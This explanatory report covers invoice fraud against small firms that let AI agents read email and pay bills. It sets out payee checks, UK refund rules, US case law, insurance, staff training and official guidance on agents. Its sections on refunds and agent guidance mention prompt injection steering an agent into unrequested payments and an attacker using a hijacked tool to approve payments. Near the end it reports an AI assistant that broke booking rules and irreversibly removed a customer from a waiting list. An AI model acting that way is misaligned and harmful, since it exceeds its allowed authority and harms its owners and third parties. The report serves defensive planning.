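Accounting software can also send the bank many payments in one file. In the EU, payers who aren't consumers may waive the check and later opt back in, according to a legal guide co-written by Siebrecht. banking.vision's *VoP Opt-Out for SEPA Files* explains that the waiver applies only to batches. Germany's financial regulator allowed a transition period for single payments that companies send through EBICS, a common link between business software and banks. A firm may have waived the check by accepting a default when it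 set up batch payments, and the owner might not connect that setting with invoice fraud.

Batch payments can be checked too. The payment company Modulr (2025) made its customers press a "Check Payees" button before they could approve single or batch payments in euros. But a person reading 40 results may skim them, particularly if several honest suppliers show up as mismatches because their trading names differ from their account names. It would be better for the software to hold every payment without a match and release the rest, so that the owner has only two or three names to look into. The agent should not be permitted to release held payments, since it may have read a fraudulent email that led to one of them.

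### British refunds and who qualifies

Since October 7, 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund many victims of authorized push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms split the refund equally, so a bank that lets criminals open accounts pays part of their victims' losses.

The rules treat some businesses as consumers. A microenterprise qualifies if it employs fewer than ten people and has either an annual turnover or a balance sheet total of no more than €2 million. The eight-person joinery would qualify with a turnover of €3 million if its balance sheet total was €1 million. Charities qualify if their annual income is below £1 million. The regulator's notes sometimes list "business transactions" as outside the rules, which could discourage an eligible firm from claiming.

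The maximum refund is £85,000 per claim, although banks may pay more. FStech's *PSR reveals 88% of money lost to APP scams reimbursed* notes that they may also deduct up to £100, but not from vulnerable customers. The victim must claim within 13 months of the payment. If the joinery lost £6,000, it could expect at least £5,900 back.

Several kinds of loss fall outside the rules:

- The payment went abroad, or to an account the payer controls.
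- It went through a system other than Faster Payments or CHAPS, which handles large same-day transfers.
- The dispute is really about the quality or delivery of goods from a genuine seller.
- The customer was grossly negligent, an exception that The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* also mentions.

The restriction on payment systems matters most for firms that automate their bills. Many British companies pay suppliers in batches through Bacs, an older system that the refund rules don't cover. A microenterprise that moves its supplier payments from a banking app to a Bacs file could lose its right to a refund without noticing.

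Customers must also pay attention to warnings, report the fraud promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report if asked. Banks seldom refuse claims on these grounds. Payment Systems Regulator (2026) data show that in the 18 months to March 31, 2026, banks rejected about 3 percent of claims for lack of care and refunded £316 million, or 88 percent of the money lost in claims that met the rules. The share was 89 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

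That 88 percent is a poor guide to what a business gets back after invoice fraud. It excludes nearly a third of the about 438,300 claims because they fell outside the rules. In UK Finance's figures, which cover businesses of every size and payments of every kind, business victims of invoice and mandate scams got back £10.6 million of the £28.0 million lost in 2025, or 38 percent, compared with 71 percent for individuals. The business share was 39 percent in 2024, so the new rules hardly changed it. Nobody publishes a separate figure for microenterprises, which probably recover more than 38 percent if their payments go through a covered system. The average business loss in these scams was about £23,000, well below the cap.

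The Payment Systems Regulator hired Frontier Economics to evaluate the policy. Frontier estimated that the rules prevent £73 million of losses a year and found no evidence that customers have become reckless, according to the regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. Outcomes still vary from bank to bank, and the regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

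### If the agent made the payment

No British regulator, ombudsman or court seems to have said publicly whether a payment by a firm's AI agent qualifies for a refund. The legal definition requires a criminal to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer into transferring funds". If the owner read the agent's summary, believed it and approved the payment, the criminal deceived a person, so the claim looks ordinary.

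The case is harder if the agent paid without asking anyone. The firm could argue that the microenterprise itself is the consumer, that a business always acts through somebody or something, and that it didn't mean to pay a criminal. The bank could answer that no person was deceived. It might also argue that giving software the power to pay was grossly negligent, or that the agent paid despite a warning the firm should have heeded. The firm's argument seems stronger where the agent accepted a false invoice as genuine, because it was doing the job the owner gave it.

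If an outsider used prompt injection to make the agent send money that nobody in the firm had asked it to send, the firm might argue that it never authorized the payment. Separate British rules require banks to refund unauthorized payments, with exceptions for customers who were grossly negligent with their login details. But the owner deliberately gave the agent access to the account, and the bank's terms may have banned such sharing. Until there is a ruling on such a case, an owner can't count on either kind of refund.

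### Four payments to the wrong account

American firms have much less protection. No national rule requires banks to check the payee's name, and a bank generally doesn't have to refund a business that was tricked into ordering a payment. *Studco v. 1st Advantage*, decided by the federal Fourth Circuit appeals court in March 2025, shows how this works when a bank's own software has flagged the wrong name. The opinion is on FindLaw as *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*.

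Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, had bought steel from Olympic Steel in Ohio for more than nine years. In October 2018 it received an email that appeared to come from Olympic and gave new bank details. The sender's address ended in .net instead of Olympic's .com, the phone numbers didn't match, and the new account was at a local credit union in Virginia. Studco didn't call to check, and paid genuine invoices to the new account in four transfers totaling $558,868.71 over ACH, the American network for routine bank transfers.

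The account belonged to Lesa Taylor, who had answered a job advertisement and apparently believed she was handling money for a real estate business. The credit union's software flagged a name mismatch on each deposit, but it produced hundreds or thousands of such warnings a day, many for trivial differences such as a missing initial, and nobody read them. Studco discovered the fraud in November, recovered nothing and had to pay Olympic again.

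The trial court ordered the credit union to repay the full amount because reasonable procedures would have revealed the mismatch. The Fourth Circuit reversed. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs business transfers, a receiving bank may rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name and number refer to different people. An unread computer warning doesn't count as knowledge, because an individual employee has to be aware of the mismatch. The court reasoned that the loss should fall on whoever dealt with the impostor and supplied the wrong number.

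Hardy, Phillips and colleagues (2025) say in *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge* that banks may rely on automated systems if they are "commercially reasonable". The opinion is more generous to banks, holding that a receiving bank has no duty to adopt routines for checking names. *Brief in Opposition* (Bredehoft and Pratt, 2025), the credit union's filing against Supreme Court review, adds that the software produced its warning only after accepting each deposit. The result of a British or European payee check reaches the payer before the money moves, while the payer can still cancel.

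Judge Wynn agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning. A sanctions alert had stopped two of Taylor's attempted overseas transfers on October 25, and a compliance manager had opened an investigation into the account. The credit union then accepted two more deposits from Studco, worth over $150,000. In Wynn's view, a court could infer that an employee had learned of the mismatch by then. But he thought Studco could seek a refund only from its own bank, JPMorgan Chase, which could then pursue the credit union.

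The rule gives banks an odd incentive not to read their own warnings, since a bank that reads them may learn what makes it liable. It also leaves little room to argue that the email fooled an AI agent rather than a person. If the joinery were American and its agent sent a payment with the firm's own login, the bank would probably treat the order as the firm's, and the joinery would still be the party that dealt with the impostor.

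### New duties for everyone who pays by ACH

Nacha, which writes the ACH rules, introduced fraud-monitoring duties in two stages in 2026. The first took effect on March 20 for sending banks and the largest other participants. The second removed the volume thresholds on June 19, as ePayResources' *Phase 2 of Fraud Monitoring Rules in Effect* (2026) confirms. The duties now apply to every business that sends ACH payments, however small.

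According to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, the rules require each participant to have procedures "reasonably intended to identify" payments that are unauthorized or were obtained under false pretenses, and to review those procedures at least once a year. False pretenses include lying about who owns an account, so the fraud against Studco would count. The rules don't prescribe a particular method, but Nacha suggests that businesses control changes to supplier and payroll details. The joinery could sensibly comply with a written policy that nobody, including the agent, changes a supplier's account before someone has phoned the supplier.

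Receiving banks also have to look for suspicious deposits. Nacha's examples include a business payment into a consumer account and an unusually large deposit into a new account. Taylor's was a new personal account that received six-figure sums from a metal fabricator. A bank that notices such a deposit can delay access to the money or send it back.

Nacha's rules don't require anyone to examine payments before processing them, and Nacha states that the rules don't change who is liable under Article 4A. Studco would therefore probably still lose its case. The rules don't cover wire transfers, which run on other systems. It is too early to measure any effect on fraud.

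### Getting the money back

Speed matters most once the money has gone. A victim should first ask its own bank to recall the payment and contact the receiving bank. An American firm should then file a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI's recovery team may then get a bank to freeze the money, but it takes on only a small share of complaints. For transfers abroad, the FBI has traditionally looked for wires of at least $50,000 reported within 72 hours, and many small-business losses would be smaller than that.

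Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, a law firm's summary, mistakenly attributes to cryptocurrency the share of business email compromise payments that the FBI reports for wires and ACH. This error makes recovery look less likely than it is, because most victims can still ask a bank for help.

Invoice fraud gives criminals time to move the money because a supplier doesn't chase a bill until it is overdue. Studco learned of its loss about seven weeks after the first false email, and the joinery after three weeks. The credit union froze Taylor's account as soon as Studco called, but the money had already left. British business victims made an average of 1.7 payments per case in 2025, which fits a fraud that changes a stored record and collects each time the firm uses it. The joinery could shorten the delay by phoning a supplier, on a number it already had, the day after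 the first payment to any new account. An agent could schedule a reminder, but a person should make the call.

Legislation in force since October 30, 2024 also lets British banks hold a suspicious outgoing payment for longer, which gives them time to reach the owner. But if the firm has given the bank an email address that the agent manages, the bank's question may go to the agent that caused the problem instead of the owner.

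### What insurance pays

A firm that can't get a refund may have insurance, but many policies cover only part of this kind of loss. Insurers call it social engineering when a criminal tricks someone into paying willingly. American crime and cyber policies often cover it through an add-on with its own limit, commonly $100,000 to $250,000, even if the main policy limit is $1 million or more. A limit of $250,000 would have covered less than half of Studco's loss. Many insurers refuse to pay unless the firm confirmed the new bank details by phone. The joinery's bookkeeper didn't, so an insurer could reject the firm's claim.

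Courts have disagreed about older policies without such an add-on. In 2018 the Sixth Circuit found computer fraud and required Travelers to cover American Tooling Center, a Michigan manufacturer that had sent about $834,000 to a criminal posing as its Chinese supplier. Two years earlier, the Fifth Circuit had denied computer fraud cover to the oil company Apache, which had also paid a false supplier, because the court considered the criminal's email only incidental to the payments. An Apache employee had phoned to confirm the new bank details, but used the number in the criminal's letter.

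New insurance terms on AI mostly address risks other than a firm's own AI agent paying a fraudster. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which cover claims that other people make against the firm, not money stolen from it. In 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition announced broader cover that included payment instructions faked with AI. That helps when a cloned voice deceives the bookkeeper, but it doesn't clearly cover a payment that the firm's own agent made.

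No standard policy wording seems to settle yet whether insurance covers a fraudulent payment made by an AI agent. Social engineering cover often requires that an employee relied on the false instruction, and an insurer could argue that an agent isn't an employee. Computer fraud cover may fit a hijacked agent better, but some policies exclude losses caused by anyone the firm had authorized to use its systems. An owner who lets an agent pay bills should ask the insurer, in writing and before a loss, whether the policy covers a payment that no person approved.

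## Training, certification and basic security in firms without security staff

Refunds and insurance help only after a firm has lost money. To prevent losses, governments and insurers mostly tell small firms to train their staff, secure their accounts and phone a supplier before changing its bank details. Researchers have studied training much more closely than phone checks, and the results for training are discouraging.

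### Ten test emails at a hospital system

UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system in California, sent its staff simulated phishing emails for eight months in 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the results for 19,789 full-time employees. The hospital system randomly assigned them to five groups and left one untrained. Many earlier studies that favored training had used laboratory volunteers or had no untrained group for comparison.

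Each employee received one test email a month, from a set of ten. When people in the four trained groups clicked the link, they saw a page about spotting phishing. Some pages only gave tips and others asked questions, and half discussed the email the person had fallen for. Untrained employees who clicked saw an ordinary error page.

| Subject of the email | Untrained group: clicked | Four trained groups: clicked |
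| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| New vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Across all ten emails, the click rate was about 12 percent in the trained groups and just under 14 percent without training, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. That difference is too large to be chance, but the click rate depended far more on which email was sent. The least effective email fooled 1.8 percent of recipients and the most effective 30.8 percent. By the end, 56 percent of all employees had clicked at least once.

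Training did so little partly because it reached so few people. Only those who clicked saw a training page that month. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and people finished 24 percent of the sessions. People who finished an interactive lesson were later 19 percent less likely to click than those who received one but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself may have helped, because people who finished a plain page of tips showed no such gain. But finishing an interactive lesson requires answering every question, so the people who did may also have been more conscientious to begin with. The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no measurable difference either, as people who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue.

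*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that a similar training page could make people more likely to fall for later emails. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), found a small benefit from training, but Ho and colleagues point out that an email that merely warned of consequences for failing again worked just as well. If most of the benefit comes from the reminder, a small firm can get it for free.

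### A firm with one bookkeeper

If ten people each received one such email a month, they would click about 16 or 17 times a year without training and about 14 times with it. But results from a hospital system may not apply to a firm of ten. The hospital employees got an automated web page that they could close at once, whereas the joinery's owner can go through last month's invoices with the bookkeeper in person. Ho and colleagues didn't test live teaching, but they say it might work better.

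The hospital also measured clicks on links, but the bookkeeper's mistake was to believe a message about a bank account, with no link involved. The trial does not show whether training would have prevented that. Most people who click in a hospital have no power to pay a supplier, while the joinery's payments depend on one or two people.

Large organizations can use employees' reports to stop email fraud in a way that a small firm can't. Lain and colleagues found that employees who reported suspicious emails helped their company detect new campaigns quickly, so the first few people to notice could protect thousands of others. The bulk payroll emails of June 2026 reached fewer than two people per organization on average, and at the joinery the only person who could report such an email might be the one it had fooled.

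Staff training doesn't change how an agent reads email. The nearest equivalent for an agent is its standing instructions, which made a large difference in 1Password's simulated workplace. Staff who have learned to check the sender's address may not see it if they read only the agent's summaries.

### Five controls and an insurance figure

Cyber Essentials is a British government certificate for basic security. In the standard version, the firm answers a questionnaire and an outside body checks the answers. The more expensive Plus version adds independent testing. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sets out the current requirements under five controls:

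| Control | Example of a requirement | Likely effect on invoice fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firewalls | Block unrequested connections from the internet | Almost none |
| Secure configuration | Remove unused accounts and software | Small |
| Security updates | Install critical fixes within 14 days | Small |
| User access control | Require a second login factor on cloud services | Makes it harder to take over a mailbox |
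| Malware protection | Block known malware or allow only approved programs | Stops some theft of passwords |

The second login factor, such as a code from a phone app, is the most useful of these against invoice fraud. According to IASME's *Important Update*, a firm now automatically fails certification if it hasn't turned on a second factor for every cloud service that offers one, even where it costs extra. But the joinery's own certificate wouldn't have stopped its loss, because the criminal broke into the timber yard's mailbox, which was the account that needed the second factor.

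The government's preferred evidence for the scheme comes from insurance claims. The technology department's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (DSIT, 2024) cites 2022 data in which certified organizations made 80 percent fewer claims than others with the same policy. NCSC later gave a figure of 92 percent, which came from the company that provides the certificate's free insurance. Neither source gives the number of claims, so it is hard to tell how much either figure could have varied by chance.

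Certified firms probably differ from others in ways that also reduce claims. Certified organizations rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organizations that had never been certified, and thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. But the most common main reason for first getting certified, given by 35 percent, was a government contract requirement. That has less to do with caution, though firms that win government contracts may be better organized in general.

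This selection effect would have to be very strong to explain the whole reduction. A 92 percent reduction means that certified firms claimed about one twelfth as often as uncertified firms. Even if the certified firms would have made 70 percent fewer claims without the certificate, the controls would still have prevented nearly three quarters of the remaining claims. So the scheme probably reduces claims, but the published figures don't show whether it reduces invoice fraud, which many cyber policies cover only through an add-on.

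There is good reason to doubt that Cyber Essentials protects firms against email fraud. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* says the five controls are meant to stop attacks from the internet that use publicly known tools. DSIT also cites a 2015 study in which the controls dealt with 99 percent of internet vulnerabilities, but these are flaws in computer systems, and a fraudster can send a polite email with a new account number without exploiting one.

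The requirements also contain nothing about AI agents, invoices or payment checks, though some of the general rules apply to an agent. A cloud service that processes the firm's email is part of the assessment, so the owner must protect the login. Administrator accounts must be used only for administration, not email, so an owner who follows the rules won't connect an inbox agent to one. However, a second login factor only confirms that the owner is the person logging in. Once the owner has logged in and given the agent access, the agent can act on a criminal's email without anyone breaking in.

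### How many firms take these steps

The UK government's survey, which ran from August to December 2025, shows how far the smallest firms lag behind:

| Measure | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second login factor | 43% | – | 79% | 90% |
| Outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Staff training in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |

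The low training figure may not matter much, given the results from San Diego. The lack of two-factor authentication is more worrying, because it usually costs little and also protects the firm's customers. More than half of micro firms still don't use it, although the share that do rose from 35 to 43 percent in a year.

Few firms have the certificate. In the survey, 12 percent of small businesses and 5 percent of all businesses (about 70,000 firms) said they followed Cyber Essentials. The Record, a security news site, reported that just over 31,000 organizations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1 percent of those eligible. That number may have grown since, and some firms in the survey may follow the rules without being certified. Another 18 percent didn't know whether they held this or a similar certificate, although the survey asked for the person most responsible for security.

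That person is rarely a specialist. Only 3 percent of the people who answered for micro businesses had an IT job, and many were owners or chief executives. One proprietor, asked where the advice came from, said, "I spoke to the family, all the grandkids are sort of into it". An outside provider is likely to know more, but fewer than half of micro firms have one.

AI-specific precautions are rarer still. About 21 percent of businesses had adopted some AI tools, and a further 10 percent were adopting them or actively considering it. Of these two groups, 24 percent had any security practice for AI, or about 7 percent of all businesses, and another 31 percent had no plans to introduce one. A practice could be as simple as a rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot, so the share with rules for an agent that reads email must be lower.

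The survey's list of controls doesn't include a procedure for confirming changed bank details. The closest item is an agreed process for dealing with fraudulent emails, which 58 percent of all businesses and 94 percent of large ones had. But staff start that process only when they suspect an email is fraudulent, and the joinery's bookkeeper didn't.

### Phoning a number the firm already had

A call-back rule applies whether or not anyone suspects fraud. Whenever someone asks to change a supplier's account number, a person at the firm phones the supplier on a number the firm already had and asks it to read out the new account number. This is better than asking whether the supplier sent an email, because it may well have sent one that day about something else.

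The call works because a criminal who has taken over the yard's mailbox can reply convincingly to any email the joinery sends, but usually can't answer the yard's office phone. As long as nobody can save the new account number before the call, it doesn't matter how well the criminal writes or whether the email fooled a bookkeeper or an agent.

No trial seems to have measured how much fraud call-backs prevent, and the evidence comes mainly from individual cases. Studco didn't call its supplier, and Apache's employee called the number in the criminal's letter. Such cases show how the check fails but not how often it works, because a firm that discovers the fraud by phone has no loss to report or take to court. The insurers that require a call presumably think it works, although the requirement also gives them a reason to refuse claims.

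The strongest argument for the rule is that it takes little time. If the joinery has 40 suppliers and each changes banks once in ten years, it would make four calls a year, or about 20 minutes' work at five minutes a call. British businesses that fall victim to this type of fraud lose about £23,000 on average. Even if the joinery faced such a loss only once in a hundred years, the calls would save it about £230 a year if they always worked.

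The rule has gaps. The firm has no known number for a new supplier, so someone has to find one independently of the invoice and ask colleagues whether the firm ordered anything. The call also doesn't stop an agent from sending old invoices to an outsider. And if an agent can update contact details from an email signature, the "known" number may have come from the criminal, so the phone number needs the same protection as the account number.

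### When nobody types the new number

Before the joinery had an agent, someone had to type the new account number into the supplier's record. That gave them a chance to phone the supplier to check, though the bookkeeper in the story didn't. An agent that updates the record itself removes that chance, because nobody at the firm handles the new number.

The phone call can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. The firm may still have a written rule that the bookkeeper phones about every change, but the bookkeeper no longer makes the changes. Automation can also shorten the time before the payment goes out, which makes it less likely that someone will mention the new bank to the yard first.

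Telling the agent to wait for a call is better than nothing, but it leaves the decision with the model that has just read the criminal's email. Preventing the agent from editing bank details at all is safer. The accounting software could hold each requested change until a person enters who made the call, whom they spoke to and when. The agent should not be able to fill in that record, since a false email might claim that the call has already happened.

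A small firm can arrange this only if its software allows it. Some products may offer only one permission for everything in a supplier's record. In that case, the owner can limit the agent to drafting bills and have people make any changes to the supplier list. This is only a small inconvenience, because supplier details rarely change.

### Official advice on agents

On May 1, 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also recommends that people approve any action that could do serious damage or is hard to reverse, and that the designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are.

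One of its examples resembles a small firm's situation. An organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

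The agencies wrote for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and they make over a hundred recommendations. An owner without technical help could follow only some of them:

| Recommendation | Could an owner do it unaided? |
| --- | --- |
| Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Yes |
| Start with little access and expand it gradually | Yes |
| Require a person's approval for serious actions | Yes, if the product has the setting |
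| Give the agent only the access its task needs | Partly, depending on the permissions on offer |
| Monitor the agent's internal steps and use of tools | Rarely |
| Test the agent with simulated attacks | No |
| Require new cryptographic proof before each privileged action | No |

The simplest recommendation, to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, is also the hardest to accept. Reading a firm's email is sensitive because the mailbox contains bank details, prices and customers' complaints, and paying bills is not low-risk. An owner who took the advice literally wouldn't connect an agent to the firm's email, yet vendors sell agents to small firms for exactly this work. The guidance also suggests considering other ways to deal with repetitive tasks, including dropping the less useful ones. For a firm with 20 bills a week, ordinary software that reads each bill into a form may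 be enough.

A later notice, which ASD (2026) published in August, is shorter. It responds to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. ASD lists small and medium businesses among the notice's readers. The advice for individuals is to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority, and have a person review and approve what they do. An owner could read and understand this in a few minutes, but it doesn't mention suppliers or bank details.

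New Business, a British site for entrepreneurs, carries similar advice from the NCSC to start small, apply existing security practices and plan for failure. It refers readers to the long joint guidance for details. One small-business owner in the British survey asked for "a really simple" guide to what to think about, but the official advice on agents doesn't yet include one that covers payments.

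An owner can apply the general principles without waiting for a guide. The agent can read mail and draft bills, while people make the payments and change the supplier records. To plan for failure, the owner could keep a sheet by the phone with the bank's fraud number and the steps for disconnecting the agent from the mailbox. A firm with an outside IT provider could ask it to set up the agent's permissions, which could take an afternoon.
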